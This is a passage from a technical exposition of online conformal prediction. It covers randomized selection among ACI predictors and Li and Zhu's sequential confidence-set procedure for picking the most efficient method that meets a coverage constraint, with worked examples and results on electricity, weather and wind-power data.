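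Hegazy and colleagues extend their approach to online prediction, where the cap controls long-run coverage. On each round, the probability of a miss is at most e^η/K times the number of predictors that miss. Averaged over time, the expected miss rate is therefore at most e^η times the average miss rate of the K predictors. The argument holds on any sequence, as long as the outcome does not depend on the current random choice and each predictor keeps updating on its own hits and misses.

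The selected set can still be full. With e^η = 2 and ten predictors, this happens only if at least six of them output full sets at once, so selection helps when their excursions occur at different times. However, the stricter coverage targets can lengthen the excursions of each copy of ACI. After a large shift that affects every copy, selection could therefore produce longer runs of full sets than a single copy would.

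### Choosing a method under a coverage constraint

A user can also look for the method with the smallest average set size among those that meet the coverage target, instead of picking a set on each round. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, keep a list of the methods that could still be the right choice. For each candidate, they compute a confidence interval for its average chance of a miss so far. They rule the method out if the whole interval is above the tolerated miss rate, and certify it if the whole interval is at or below that rate. The list contains every method that they have not ruled out and whose average set size is no larger than the smallest among the certified methods.

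With a probability chosen in advance, the most efficient method that truly meets the constraint stays on the list throughout, even if the user checks the list after every round. Other methods on the list may violate the constraint, and the guarantee does not extend to the coverage of whichever method the user picks.

Li and Zhu use an example to show why a full set can be hard to remove from the list. The outcome is 1 with an unknown probability p and 0 otherwise. One method always outputs the interval from 0 to 1/2 and misses with probability p, and the other always outputs the full range from 0 to 1. The shorter interval is the right choice if p is at most the tolerated rate τ. But if p equals τ, any valid procedure has only a small chance of ever removing the full set. If p is slightly below τ, removing it reliably takes on the order of 1/(τ − p)² rounds, or 10,000 for τ = 0.10 and p =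 0.09.

ACI and quantile tracking are hard to certify when the tolerated rate τ equals α, because they steer the miss rate to exactly α and so stay at the boundary. In a simulation by Li and Zhu with a 95% target, their procedure certified a method at the boundary in only 0.1% of 3,000-round runs. After 2,250 rounds, the confidence intervals still extended about 1.9 percentage points to each side on average. Li and Zhu suggest setting τ slightly above α, which makes certification possible eventually.

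In tests on electricity, weather and wind-power data with a 95% coverage target, the procedure dropped one method despite its high coverage, because a certified competitor had narrower intervals. On French electricity prices, ACI left the list and later returned. The theory requires every set to have a finite cost. If cost is the average length so far, a method that has ever output an infinite interval is off the list whenever a competitor with finite intervals is certified. A user who includes ACI therefore has to assign its infinite intervals a finite length, and the length chosen can determine whether ACI stays on the list.
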